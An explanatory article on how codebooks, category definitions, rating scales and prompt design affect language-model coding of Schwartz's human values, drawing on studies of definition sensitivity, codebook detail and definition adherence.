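# How codebooks, category definitions and rating scales affect language-model coding of values

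## How language models code texts for values

Value coding means labeling a text with the values it expresses, or scoring how strongly it expresses them. Social scientists have long done this by hand, or by counting words listed in a dictionary, to study newspapers, party manifestos and social media. Many now use large language models to do it. Some use one model to code another's replies, to find out which values an AI assistant's advice expresses.

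The coder is the person or model that assigns codes to a text. Coders work from a codebook, a set of written instructions that names and defines the categories, explains how to tell them apart and gives examples. Human coders usually get training too. A language model gets a prompt, and relies on what it learned in training for anything the prompt doesn't cover. Two researchers can write different but defensible prompts for the same set of values and get different codes for the same text. These differences matter most when they change a study's conclusions.

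Codes come in several forms. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had language models rank the three best-fitting values out of ten for each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and treated the top one as the answer. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) coded whole interviews, and a majority vote among six experts produced three values for each. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) instead prompts the model to rate every value from 1 to 5 and assigns each value that reaches 4, so one text can end up with several values or none.

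### Schwartz's ten values

All three studies take their categories from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz treats values as broad goals that people hold across situations and use to judge actions, policies and each other. His *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values by the goal behind each.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-Direction | Thinking and acting independently; creating and exploring |
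| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success, shown by competence that society recognises |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts and impulses that would upset others or break social norms |
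| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

The rows follow the order in which Schwartz places the values around a circle, which closes with Universalism next to Self-Direction. Neighbouring values share motives. Achievement and Power, for example, both concern social esteem. Values on opposite sides conflict, as pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping somebody else. The circle can be summarised by two axes, one running from self-enhancement (Power, Achievement) to self-transcendence (Universalism, Benevolence) and the other from openness to change (Self-Direction, Stimulation) to conservation (Security, Conformity, Tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

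Tradition and Conformity are so similar that they share a single wedge of the circle of values, with Tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side (Schwartz, 2022). Both involve subordinating oneself to social expectations. For Conformity, these come from people one deals with, such as parents, teachers or bosses, while for Tradition they come from inherited customs and ideas. This distinction is hard to draw from a single sentence, and models do tend to confuse neighbouring values.

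The circle is a continuum, so researchers can divide it more finely. A 2012 revision of the theory has 19 values. It splits Security, for instance, into personal and societal security, and Benevolence into caring and dependability. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) use this version for a large corpus of political text in *ValuesML*. They also compare it with the other common scheme, Moral Foundations Theory. Its categories, which include care, fairness and loyalty, are moral intuitions that people typically feel when they perceive a violation. They think moral foundations suit the study of moralised language, while Schwartz's scheme also covers goals that need not be moral, such as power.

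### A reply with three arguable values

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for advice about a job, and the assistant replies, "You might turn down the promotion; your father needs you, and he has always relied on the family." A language model coding this reply has to decide which value it expresses.

Benevolence is the clearest fit, because the reason offered is the welfare of someone close. Tradition could also apply, because "always" indicates that this family has a standing practice of looking after its own, and the reply recommends continuing it. How well Tradition fits depends on the definition. Schwartz's definition in the table refers to culture and religion, while *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024) explicitly includes family traditions in its definition for human coders. Security is arguable too, since Schwartz's definition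 covers the stability of relationships and the father depends on this relationship. The Common Cause Foundation's (2023) redrawn map of Schwartz's value items places "Family security" in the Security region.

The reply is not unusual. The European Social Survey (2023) similarly notes that a single behaviour, such as churchgoing, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence together. A codebook can settle what the coder should record. If it asks for the value the reply most directly expresses, the coder would probably record Benevolence; if it asks for every value present, the coder may record Benevolence, Tradition and Security. Both rules are reasonable, but a study that used the second would report more Tradition and Security.

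### Whose value the code records

The value a text expresses is easily confused with the value its author holds or the value the coder prefers. The reply about the father appeals to care for a parent, but one reply cannot establish whether the assistant holds that value. A coder that would favour taking the promotion should still record the appeal to care.

Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues say human coders should mark the values in the text, "and not the values of the author". Their hardest examples concern abortion. If a sentence describes an association that opposes abortion and promotes the value of life, the code is Tradition, presented as attained. If the sentence focuses on how hard it becomes for women to obtain an abortion, the code is Universalism, presented as constrained. The coder's own view of abortion should not affect either code. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared their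 coders' personal priorities with the codes they assigned and found only weak and unsystematic associations. This is reassuring about trained experts but is not evidence about language models. Chetvergov and colleagues apply the same principle to models, which should identify the value expressed in the situation regardless of what the model would prefer or whether the situation is morally acceptable.

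Inferring writers' values from their texts requires separate evidence. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) looks for such evidence by correlating values extracted from Reddit with values from a questionnaire. The study also separates relevance from stance. Its human coders first ranked sentences by how much they expressed a value, whether for or against it, and judged stance in a separate task. Without that separation, an attack on tradition and a defence of it could get the same code.

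### The parts of a coding prompt

A coding prompt can have eight parts, and a researcher can change each one independently. The wording below is invented to fit the reply about the father.

| Part | Possible wording or choice |
|---|---|
| Task | "Decide which value the assistant's reply expresses." |
| Labels (the category names) | "Benevolence", "Tradition", "Security" and so on |
| Definitions | "Benevolence: concern for the welfare of people one is close to." |
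| Boundary rules | "If the reason given is a relative's welfare, choose Benevolence over Security." |
| Order | Labels listed alphabetically, around the circle or at random |
| Answer format | "Return one label", or "Rate every value from 1 to 5" |
| Worked examples | Another reply, shown with its correct code |
| Reasoning instruction | "Explain step by step which motive the reply appeals to, then give the label." |

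Many prompts leave some of these out. Chetvergov and colleagues' prompt asks, in Russian, which of Schwartz's basic values the text most clearly expresses. It lists the ten labels in English, in their order around Schwartz's circle, and requests a single JSON object (a machine-readable format with named fields) containing three ranked labels and a rationale of at most 25 words. It has no definitions, boundary rules or worked examples. The request for a rationale is not quite a reasoning instruction either, because in the published sample output the rationale comes after the labels and so can only justify a choice already written down.

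The twelve human coders in the same study had a codebook with a definition and examples for each value, which they could consult throughout. The models had no codebook and relied on what they had learned in training about the ten value names. This is a sensible way to find out what models already associate with Schwartz's labels, but it provides much less evidence of how well they would follow a codebook.

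### What a human codebook contains

The corpus of Scharfbillig and colleagues shows how much work human coding of values can take. It covers 2,648 texts and 74,231 sentences in nine languages: Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. Most of the texts are news articles, and 294 are excerpts from party manifestos. A team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the project between May 2023 and April 2024 with 66 coders, all of whom had research experience with values.

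Their codebook, the guide by Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, gives a definition of each of the 19 values, the personal motivation behind it, and example sentences. Human coders also record whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. In *Touché 2024*, a shared task that used the corpus to test automatic coders, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence about a defence budget that "went out of control", which is coded as Power (resources), constrained. The word "defence" might have led a reader to choose Security, but the guide forbids coding by keyword. For the same reason, a mention of budgets or costs is coded as Power only if it is an essential part of the sentence.

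Many of the boundary rules depend on who benefits. Safety for oneself, family or friends counts as personal Security, and safety for a social group or a whole country counts as societal Security. Benevolence and Universalism are divided in a similar way. If a sentence is about protecting a group, the code depends on the motive, with care for vulnerable people coded as Universalism and concern for order or stability as Security. Human coders should consult the surrounding text only if the sentence is unclear alone, and should not judge whether its claims are true. For example, a false claim that vitamin C prevents COVID infection is still coded as personal Security, attained.

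When several values seem possible, human coders look for the dominant one and record two only if they cannot choose. Under these rules, the reply about the father would most likely be coded as Benevolence. In a similar case in the guide, saving money for a child's future counts as caring Benevolence and not as Security. But with 19 values, the reply is harder to code, because "needs you" suggests caring and "has always relied on" suggests dependability.

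After reading the guide, human coders practised on flashcards, each showing a sentence and a set of candidate values, at four levels of difficulty (the English set had 238 cards). Finally, they all coded the same political speech, Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address, and discussed the results within their language groups. Throughout the campaign, the team discussed difficult cases at weekly meetings and added the decisions to the guide. Two experts independently coded most texts, and senior experts called curators resolved the disagreements. A model given the finished guide in its prompt gets the written rules but not the practice or discussion, which a researcher can only partly replace by adding worked examples.

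The team picked news articles likely to contain values, because earlier work suggested that only about a third of texts have any identifiable value content. A coder that does well on this corpus might therefore still find too many values in ordinary prose. The corpus also contains no assistants' replies, so the results may not apply to them.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which both give the same code. It flatters coders who could agree by luck. Suppose two coders decide whether each text expresses Security, and each says yes half the time. Guessing alone would make them agree on half the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

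$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. If observed agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The correction lowers the score more when a value is rare. If each coder finds Hedonism in only 10% of texts, chance agreement is already 82% (mostly shared "no" answers), and 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of about 0.44. Chance matters much less when coders use ten labels about equally often. The pairs of human coders in the Russian study agreed on 62.4% of texts, for a kappa of 0.582.

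Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two coders and texts that some of them skipped, and on a rating scale it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Both statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Scharfbillig and colleagues report an alpha of 0.546 for the ten values and 0.486 for the 19, measured before curation. Both are below the commonly cited threshold of 0.667, but such scores are not unusual when humans code texts for values.

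Coders can agree and both be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires a reference, ideally expert labels (codes from trained people). Precision is the share of a coder's uses of a label that match the reference. Recall is the share of the texts with that label in the reference that the coder finds. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested were right five times in six when they applied the Universalism label (precision 0.833), but they missed more than half of the texts that should have had it (recall 0.475). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low, and here it is about 0.6. A study that counted these codes would understate how common Universalism is.

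All these accuracy figures depend on the reference labels. In the Russian study, two other language models labelled the texts, and the researchers kept only those on which both chose the same value, which probably favours clear cases. At least one of two human coders then chose the reference value for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. Doubtful reference labels do not seem to explain most of the tested models' errors, though, because the models' overall accuracy rose only from 68.3% on the full set to 70.6% on the texts for which both humans chose the reference value.

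## How much a category definition changes the codes

A researcher can measure how much a definition matters without expert labels. The same model codes the same texts under two defensible definitions of one concept, and the researcher counts the texts whose code changes. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, call the share of texts whose code changes "definition sensitivity". Some of these changes may be due only to wording, because models also change some codes when a definition is reworded but its requirements stay the same. The researchers therefore also measure the share of texts whose code changes under such rewording, which they call the "paraphrase floor".

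Both measures start from the flip rate between two prompts, $d$ and $d'$:

$$\delta(d,d') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[y_{u,d} \neq y_{u,d'}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that the model coded under both prompts, and $y_{u,d}$ is its code for text $u$ under prompt $d$. The term in the sum is 1 if the two codes differ and 0 if they match. A concept usually has more than two definitions, so the measures average over pairs:

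$$S = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{def}}|}\sum_{(d,d') \in P_{\text{def}}} \delta(d,d') \qquad F = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{par}}|}\sum_{(d,d') \in P_{\text{par}}} \delta(d,d')$$

$S$ is definition sensitivity, and $P_{\text{def}}$ contains every pair of competing definitions (four definitions make six pairs). $F$ is the paraphrase floor, and $P_{\text{par}}$ contains the pairs of wordings of the same definition. The gap is $S - F$, in percentage points, and the ratio is $S/F$.

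Suppose a model codes 200 assistant replies for Benevolence. A rival definition changes 36 of the codes, and a paraphrase of the original definition changes 12. Definition sensitivity is 36/200 = 18%, and the floor, which is the share changed by the paraphrase, is 12/200 = 6%. The gap is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 3. The gap equals 24 replies, but that isn't necessarily the number changed by the rival definition's content, because the 12 that changed under the paraphrase need not be among the 36. Definition sensitivity also doesn't measure the change in the share of replies coded for Benevolence. That share falls by 18 percentage points if all 36 codes change from yes to no, and stays the same if 18 change in each direction.

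### Six contested concepts

Mamaev and colleagues applied these measures to protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism (disputing mainstream claims about climate change) and fake news. None of the six is a value, so the results apply to value coding only by analogy.

Twenty-five definitions came from published codebooks and studies: five for protest and four for each of the other five concepts. Two paraphrases each of seven definitions brought the number of prompts to 39. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, coded each text as "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". "Indeterminate" was for texts that lack a fact the definition requires, such as the size of a crowd. There were 4,908 news-derived texts for protest and assassination, with the assassination texts used again for terrorism, and 600 texts for each of the other three concepts.

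| Concept | Definition sensitivity (%) | Paraphrase floor (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1 | 5.6–12.0 | 3.9–7.0 |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7 | 11.7–15.2 | 2.7–4.6 |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1 | 10.9–13.9 | 2.0–3.0 |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0 | 1.4–2.2 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4 | 7.6–11.8 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0 | 4.9–22.2 | 1.8–2.9 |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models. Across the table, definition sensitivity lies between 2.9% and 61.0%, the floor between 1.4% and 22.2%, and the ratio between 1.8 and 7.0. For every concept and model, swapping definitions changed more codes on average than rewording one.

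One of the protest texts describes about a dozen people outside a high school who want a school board member to resign. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset counts a demonstration of three or more people, while the Mass Mobilization Protest Data requires at least 50. All three models included the text under the first definition and excluded it under the second, giving the minimum of 50 as their reason. Across the same 3,249 protest texts, differences like this moved Qwen's share of "include" codes from 5.5% under the strictest definition to 66.1% under the loosest. The order of the five definitions by share of "include" codes was the same for every model.

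The figures for hate speech are low because no model included more than 3.3% of those texts under any definition, which left few codes that could differ between definitions. Yet Gemma's share of "include" codes still ranged from 0.3% to 2.8%, so the choice of definition could change the measured amount of hate speech about ninefold. A rare value might behave the same way, with low definition sensitivity but very unstable counts.

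The high figures are also inflated, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately filled the protest and assassination samples with borderline cases, such as small crowds and failed attempts, where the choice of definition changes the code. They drew the other three samples at random, so the difference between the protest and hate speech figures mostly reflects the difference in sampling.

The researchers also had no control over Sonnet's temperature, the setting that governs randomness in a model's output. When they repeated some batches with the identical prompt, 8.2% of Sonnet's codes changed. For assassination, 12.2% changed, compared with a paraphrase floor of 12.1%, so rewording the definition had no visible effect beyond that of rerunning the model. A paraphrase floor is hard to interpret without repeating the identical prompt.

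### Why the fake news figure misleads

Sonnet's definition sensitivity for fake news was 61.0%, the highest figure in the study. This does not mean that Sonnet assessed 600 claims individually and reached a different judgment on 366 of them.

Some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the outlet that published the item, but the texts are single-sentence claims that contain no such facts. Sonnet received the texts in twelve batches of at most 50 and usually gave every claim in a batch the same answer. It excluded nearly every claim under one definition and called nearly every claim indeterminate under two others. Under the remaining definition, it called four batches indeterminate and excluded the other eight.

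Those blanket answers are enough to reproduce the headline figure. Two definitions with the same blanket answer disagree on 0% of the claims, and two with different ones on about 100%. The definition with split batches disagrees with the others on a third or two-thirds. Averaged over the six pairs, this gives

$$\frac{0 + 100 + 100 + 33 + 67 + 67}{6} \approx 61\%$$

The floor of 22.2% has the same origin. Sonnet excluded every claim under both paraphrases of the split definition, so the paraphrases don't differ from each other, and the original wording differs from each of them by 33%, on the same four batches. The average difference across the three pairs is therefore 22.2%. When the researchers reran one of those four batches with an unchanged prompt, all 50 codes switched from indeterminate to exclude.

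The sample effectively has twelve members instead of 600, and resampling whole batches gives a 95% confidence interval of 17.8 to 59.7 points for the gap. Almost all the changes are between "no" and "cannot tell". Sonnet never coded more than 0.8% of the claims as fake news, so a count of fake news would have stayed close to zero under every definition. Gemma and Qwen, coding the same claims, had sensitivities of 17.2% and 14.3%.

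### Did the rule cause the change?

A flip rate above the floor shows that the definition affects the codes, but not whether the changes are correct. The study has no expert labels to settle that, though it includes some indirect checks.

In a comprehension check, the researchers gave each model a definition with no text to code and asked what the rule required. On the prompts for protest and assassination, Gemma answered 48 of 50 questions correctly, Qwen 49 and Sonnet 48. On the other four concepts, which include fake news, Gemma got 83 of 88 and Qwen 86; the paper gives no score for Sonnet. Qwen had scored only 53 in an earlier run, mostly because a length limit cut off its answers. The models could generally extract the rule from the prompt, which rules out one explanation for bad codes, but a model that can state a rule may still fail to apply it to a text.

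The direction of the flips is better evidence that the models apply the definition. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, tightened its definition between 2021 and 2024, and the later edition leaves out labour strikes and strikers' pickets. If a model applies the stricter rule, texts should move from "include" to "exclude" and hardly ever back, whereas arbitrary reactions to new wording would be less lopsided. Of the 274 texts that Gemma moved between these two codes, 264 went in the expected direction. For Qwen it was 284 of 292, and for Sonnet 309 of 323.

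Sonnet's totals on the same pair show why studies should report the flip rate and the count separately. Sonnet changed 20.3% of its codes, but its share of "include" codes fell by only 1.7 points. Moves from "include" to "exclude" alone would have lowered that share by about nine points, but moves from "indeterminate" to "include" made up most of the difference.

One definition of assassination is the Global Terrorism Database's definition with the added condition that the target dies. Any text that meets this stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Of the texts that the models included under the stricter definition, they also included 90.4–95.5% under the looser one. They must have coded the other 4.5–9.6% wrongly under at least one of the two definitions.

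Mamaev and colleagues suggest that when definition sensitivity is close to the floor, the codes probably reflect the model's prior notion of the concept. Sensitivity could also be low because the texts contain few cases on which the definitions differ, as with hate speech. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs texts that should clearly receive different codes under the two definitions.

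### What a more detailed codebook adds

A researcher can change a definition by replacing it, or by keeping the concept and explaining it at greater length. If expert labels are available, the researcher can check whether the extra detail makes the codes more accurate.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on political event coding, which records who did what to whom in the news. Given a text and two named actors, the model picks one of 15 actions, such as promising aid, making a demand or protesting. Some boundaries are subtle. Announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as threatening, carrying it out counts as protesting, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding.

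Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters coded 1,033 examples with three levels of guidance. The simplest prompt listed only the category names. The compact codebook added short definitions and sorted the categories into four broad groups. The enriched codebook added worked examples, rules for telling announced actions from completed ones, and notes on categories that coders often confuse. One note says peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, not military mobilisation.

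| Guidance | 15 actions | Cooperation or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.457 | 0.893 |
| Compact codebook | 0.574 | – |
| Enriched codebook | 0.633 | 0.914 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all categories, in which a rare category counts as much as a common one. About two-thirds of the improvement on the 15 actions came with the compact codebook, which scored between 0.075 and 0.146 higher than names alone in each of the four models. The enriched codebook added another 0.031 to 0.082, though for one model the confidence interval extended to about zero. When the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, the names were nearly sufficient. Definitions helped most in telling neighbouring categories apart, which is where the models in the Russian study went wrong with Schwartz's values.

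The enriched codebook combines examples, boundary notes and rules about completed actions, so the experiment can't show which of these improved the scores. The models are also small by current standards. Despite the better scores, the codes were not stable. Reversing the order of the entries in the enriched codebook changed 21.2% of the codes assigned to a subset of the examples, while accuracy hardly changed.

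In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested the parts of three codebooks from experimental economics. One codebook separates promises from empty talk in the chat messages of a public goods game. The other two rate how many steps of strategic reasoning a player's message shows, a concept from game theory. Each codebook contains category definitions, a description of the game and worked examples, and the two on strategic reasoning also explain the theory. The researchers added, shortened and removed these parts separately and measured how often four models matched the label two human coders had agreed on.

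Replacing one-line category descriptions with the full definitions and background raised the accuracy of GPT 5.4, the largest OpenAI model in the study, from 47.4% to 81.3% on strategic reasoning in one game and from 49.6% to 81.0% in another. Accuracy on promises rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%, which is within the noise. Çelebi and Penczynski infer that models can already recognize a promise but need the prompt to explain the categories of strategic reasoning.

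The parts of a codebook partly substituted for one another. In the first strategic task, when the category descriptions were one line long, explaining the theory helped a good deal, but describing the game helped little or did harm unless the prompt also explained the theory. Once the prompt had full definitions, neither added much for the two large models. Worked examples also helped less when the prompt had full definitions. In the same task, they raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 37.4 points when added to the one-line prompt, but by only 2.6 when added to the full text.

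Promises were an exception, because examples still added 14 points on top of the full definitions. This may be because the promise codebook has far more examples per category than the others. Another possible explanation is that the human coders distinguished promises from empty talk in a way the definition did not state.

More text doesn't always improve coding. In the first strategic task, the two smaller models did best with full definitions and little or no background. Even for GPT 5.4, adding further explanation to an already detailed codebook made no significant difference. Paraphrasing the prompts, by translating them into Turkish or German and back, changed accuracy by less than one point in all four models when there were no worked examples. This is encouraging, but it is not a paraphrase floor, because accuracy stays the same when as many codes turn wrong as turn right, and because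 the test used only texts on which two people had already agreed.

Value coding probably partly resembles both tasks. The models in the Russian study did fairly well when given only the ten value names, so they can already apply much of Schwartz's scheme without definitions. But "Security" and "Benevolence" are also ordinary words, and their ordinary meanings don't cover exactly the same things as Schwartz's. Definitions should help most with passages that fit one meaning but not the other.

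### Definitions of values

The models in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues made one large error of this sort. Given only the category names, they coded 29.5% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence, but only 2.9% of the Benevolence texts as Universalism. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, coded 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence. Chetvergov and colleagues examined 23 texts on which at least half of the models made this mistake, and found that a concern for everyone had usually been reduced to care between individuals. A definition that limits Benevolence to people one is close to, and assigns everyone else to Universalism, directly addresses this error, though it is unknown whether it would have prevented it.

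*Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) provides more evidence that coders can find values too readily. GPT-4 coded posts from the Russian network VKontakte for all ten values, five times per post, and three experts separately judged 200 posts for each value. When the majority of its five runs decided the code, GPT-4 found 89% of the posts in which most experts saw the value, but only 44% of its positive codes matched theirs. For Universalism, it missed none of these posts, but the experts rejected four out of five of its positive codes. Its results were better for Benevolence, where it found 96% of the posts and 59% of its positive codes matched the experts'.

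Requiring more runs to agree helped only up to a point. When a code had to appear in all five runs, precision rose to 0.58 on average and recall fell to 0.59. Many of the doubtful codes were therefore ones that GPT-4 assigned in every run, which a stricter agreement rule can't remove. Some may be defensible, since the experts agreed poorly on these posts (an average multi-rater kappa of 0.30).

The disagreements clustered around certain topics. In a later comparison, experts coded posts such as "I follow a healthy lifestyle" as conservation because they thought a wish for health includes a fear of illness. GPT-4 tended to code these posts as openness to change, apparently treating them as posts about self-improvement. It did much the same with posts about exhaustion and some about attachment to other people. Overall, it assigned openness to change to about 10% of the posts that experts had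 placed under self-transcendence, and to about as many of those under conservation.

A written definition can rule out readings like these. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) compared several models, prompts and instruction languages on social media posts in a language other than English, again with Schwartz's values. They argue that a post may allow several plausible readings, but that definitions taken from the theory narrow the choice and make the coder less likely to find values without good grounds. They also revised their prompts repeatedly after analysing the errors, which reduced misattributions and brought the codes closer to the experts'. This study is the most direct support here for careful definitions in value coding itself. Different models still interpreted the values differently, so the choice of model matters even with a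 good prompt.

For the posts about health, calibration might mean adding a rule that a wish to stay healthy counts as Security. The rule would probably improve agreement with those experts, but it would also settle a question that Schwartz's short definition leaves open, and another team could reasonably decide the other way. Calibration can therefore change a concept while appearing only to clarify it. It can also fit the prompt to the particular texts the team examined, so the team needs to check the improvement on texts it didn't use in the revisions.

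How a codebook defines "expressing" a value affects the codes for every value. In *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), the instructions to human coders count violating a value as expressing it, so "I never went to church" expresses Tradition. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), which uses the nine-language corpus of Scharfbillig and colleagues, similarly counts a value as present whether the human coders marked it as attained, constrained, or unclear between the two. Such a broad definition suits a study of which values people talk about, but a study of which values an assistant's advice promotes would need a narrower one, and many of its codes would rightly differ.

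### Two definitions of Benevolence

The reply about the promotion ("your father needs you, and he has always relied on the family") shows how a flip can be legitimate. Take two definitions that a careful researcher might write:

- Benevolence is present if the text gives the welfare of someone close as a reason.
- Benevolence is present if the text gives the welfare of someone close as a reason and presents the care as freely given, not as a duty.

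Under the shorter definition the answer is yes, because the father's need is the reason for turning down the promotion. Under the longer one it is doubtful. "He has always relied on the family" sounds like an obligation, but the reply doesn't show whether the user wants to help or feels bound to. A coder should choose "indeterminate" if that option exists, and otherwise has to guess. If the code changes between the two definitions, the coder has done what the researcher asked, because a study using the shorter definition would measure care and one using the longer definition would measure willing care.

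A third definition, which counts concern for anyone's welfare, would not change the code for this reply, because both definitions cover a father. It would change the code for a reply such as "You might spend Saturdays at the shelter; the people there have nowhere else to go." Whether two definitions of Benevolence produce different results therefore depends on the texts being coded. Switching between these two could change almost no codes in a set of replies about family problems, but many in replies about charity or migration.

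A change in codes is unwanted when only the wording of the definition has changed. Suppose the researcher rewrites the shorter definition as "The text appeals to the good of a person one is close to." The requirement is the same, so every flip, in either direction, is noise. When the requirement does change, the researcher can say beforehand which texts should flip and in which direction. Flips in other texts, or in the wrong direction, are still noise.

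Sorting flips in this way relies on paraphrases that preserve the rule, and it is easy to write one that doesn't. Schwartz's Benevolence concerns people with whom one has frequent contact, which researchers often shorten to "close others". The two phrases can lead to different codes when a reply recommends kindness to a disliked colleague at the next desk, or to a sister the user has not seen for ten years. If such replies flip, the paraphrase floor rises, and the researcher might blame the model for a change in meaning that the paraphrase introduced. Researchers can only tell whether this has happened by reading the texts that flip under a paraphrase.

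## Whether the coder follows the definition or the label's name

A coder can score high on accuracy without applying the codebook's definitions. Suppose an assistant tells a user, "Stay with your sister this week; she is grieving and needs company." A coder that applies Schwartz's definition of Benevolence will record Benevolence, and so will one that ignores the definition and relies on the word's ordinary meaning. To tell the two coders apart, a researcher needs cases in which the label's name and its definition point to different codes. Definition adherence is the degree to which codes follow the supplied definition in such cases.

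Real codebooks sometimes define a category differently from the ordinary meaning of its label. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2025) tested models on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan whose category "riot" excludes clashes with the police. An early version of the paper, Halterman and Keith (2024), includes the codebook's example of a mob that beat up officers over a gambling raid. The codebook classifies this as a "violent political demonstration", though many people would call it a riot. If one text in fifty describes such a clash, a coder that follows the label's name instead of the definition gets all of these texts wrong but loses only two percentage points of accuracy.

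### Attaching definitions to the wrong labels

Researchers can also create the conflict on purpose. They take a codebook and a set of texts with expert labels, and attach each definition to a different label, so that no label keeps its own. The definitions themselves stay the same. The model then codes the texts with the altered codebook. Here is how that might look for three of Schwartz's values:

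| Definition | Usual label | Label in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Benevolence | Power |
| Status, and control over people and resources | Power | Tradition |
| Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition | Benevolence |

The reply about the grieving sister fits the first definition, so a coder that follows the altered codebook should answer "Power".

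If the coder answers "Benevolence", it has kept the original pairing. It may have ignored the definitions, or it may have read them and treated the new pairing as a mistake. "Tradition" matches neither pairing, which suggests that the coder misread the reply or that the contradictory codebook confused it. "Kindness" would be invalid because the codebook has no such label.

Definition adherence is then the share of texts that receive the reassigned label:

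$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = \ell_{\pi(j_i)}\right], \qquad \pi(j) \neq j$$

Here $y_i$ is the code for text $i$, $j_i$ is the category the experts chose for it, and $\ell_{\pi(j)}$ is the label now paired with the definition of category $j$.

The test works only with texts that clearly fit one definition. The earlier reply about turning down a promotion because a father "has always relied on the family" is ambiguous. If the coder answers "Benevolence", it may have followed the label's name, or it may have read the reply as an appeal to family custom and correctly chosen the label that now carries the definition of Tradition. Even with clear texts, the code shows only which pairing of label and definition the answer matches, so any explanation of the coder's choice is still a guess.

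### Results from three political codebooks

The largest published test of this kind concerns politics, so it applies to values only by analogy. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used three datasets prepared by Halterman and Keith: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. For each dataset, they rearranged the codebook in ten ways and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, code the same 1,000 documents with each version.

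| Dataset | Labels | Reassigned definition (%) | Original label (%) | Another label (%) | Invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Mistral-7B kept the original label more often than it followed the reassigned definition on all three datasets. Random labelling would match the reassigned definition in 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of cases, so the model did little better than chance on two datasets and slightly worse than chance on the protests.

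The definitions did have some effect. A coder that ignored them would keep the original label about as often after the rearrangement as it does with the normal codebook. This is roughly what happened on the protests, where the model scored 0.64 with the normal codebook and kept the original label in 56% of cases after the rearrangement. On the Pakistani reports, however, it scored 0.55 with the normal codebook but kept the original label in only 21% of cases. (The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each category in proportion to its size, so the comparison is rough.) The rearranged definitions clearly changed the model's codes for the Pakistani reports, but rarely to the labels that matched those definitions.

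Mishra and colleagues also tried a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 200 documents per dataset with a single rearrangement. It followed the reassigned definition for 24.5% of both the protests and the Pakistani reports, compared with 16.5% and 6.0% for Mistral-7B on the same documents. It never followed the reassigned definition on the manifestos, where it kept the original label in 49.5% of cases. Size doesn't explain the results well, because the much smaller Llama-3-8B followed the reassigned definition for 28.0% of the protests, more than the 70B model did.

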